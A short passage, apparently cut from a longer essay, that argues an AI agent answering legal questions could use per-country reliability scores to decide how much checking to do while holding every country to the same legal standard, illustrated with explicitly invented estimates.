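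A system that handles millions of requests can't investigate every rule, but a score might help it decide how much checking to do in each country. With the invented starting estimates, about 40 of every 100 rules would be unsound in the first country and 5 in the second, so an hour of checking would find eight times as many defects in the first. The agent could search more sources there, or pass more cases to a local lawyer, and still apply the same standard in both countries. A mistake in the score would then lead to a slower answer or a less thorough check, which is less harmful than applying a different rule about whether the law counts. The less thorough check is the more serious problem, because the agent could miss a secret or backdated rule in a high-scoring country, so it should look harder whenever a user gives it a specific reason for doubt.
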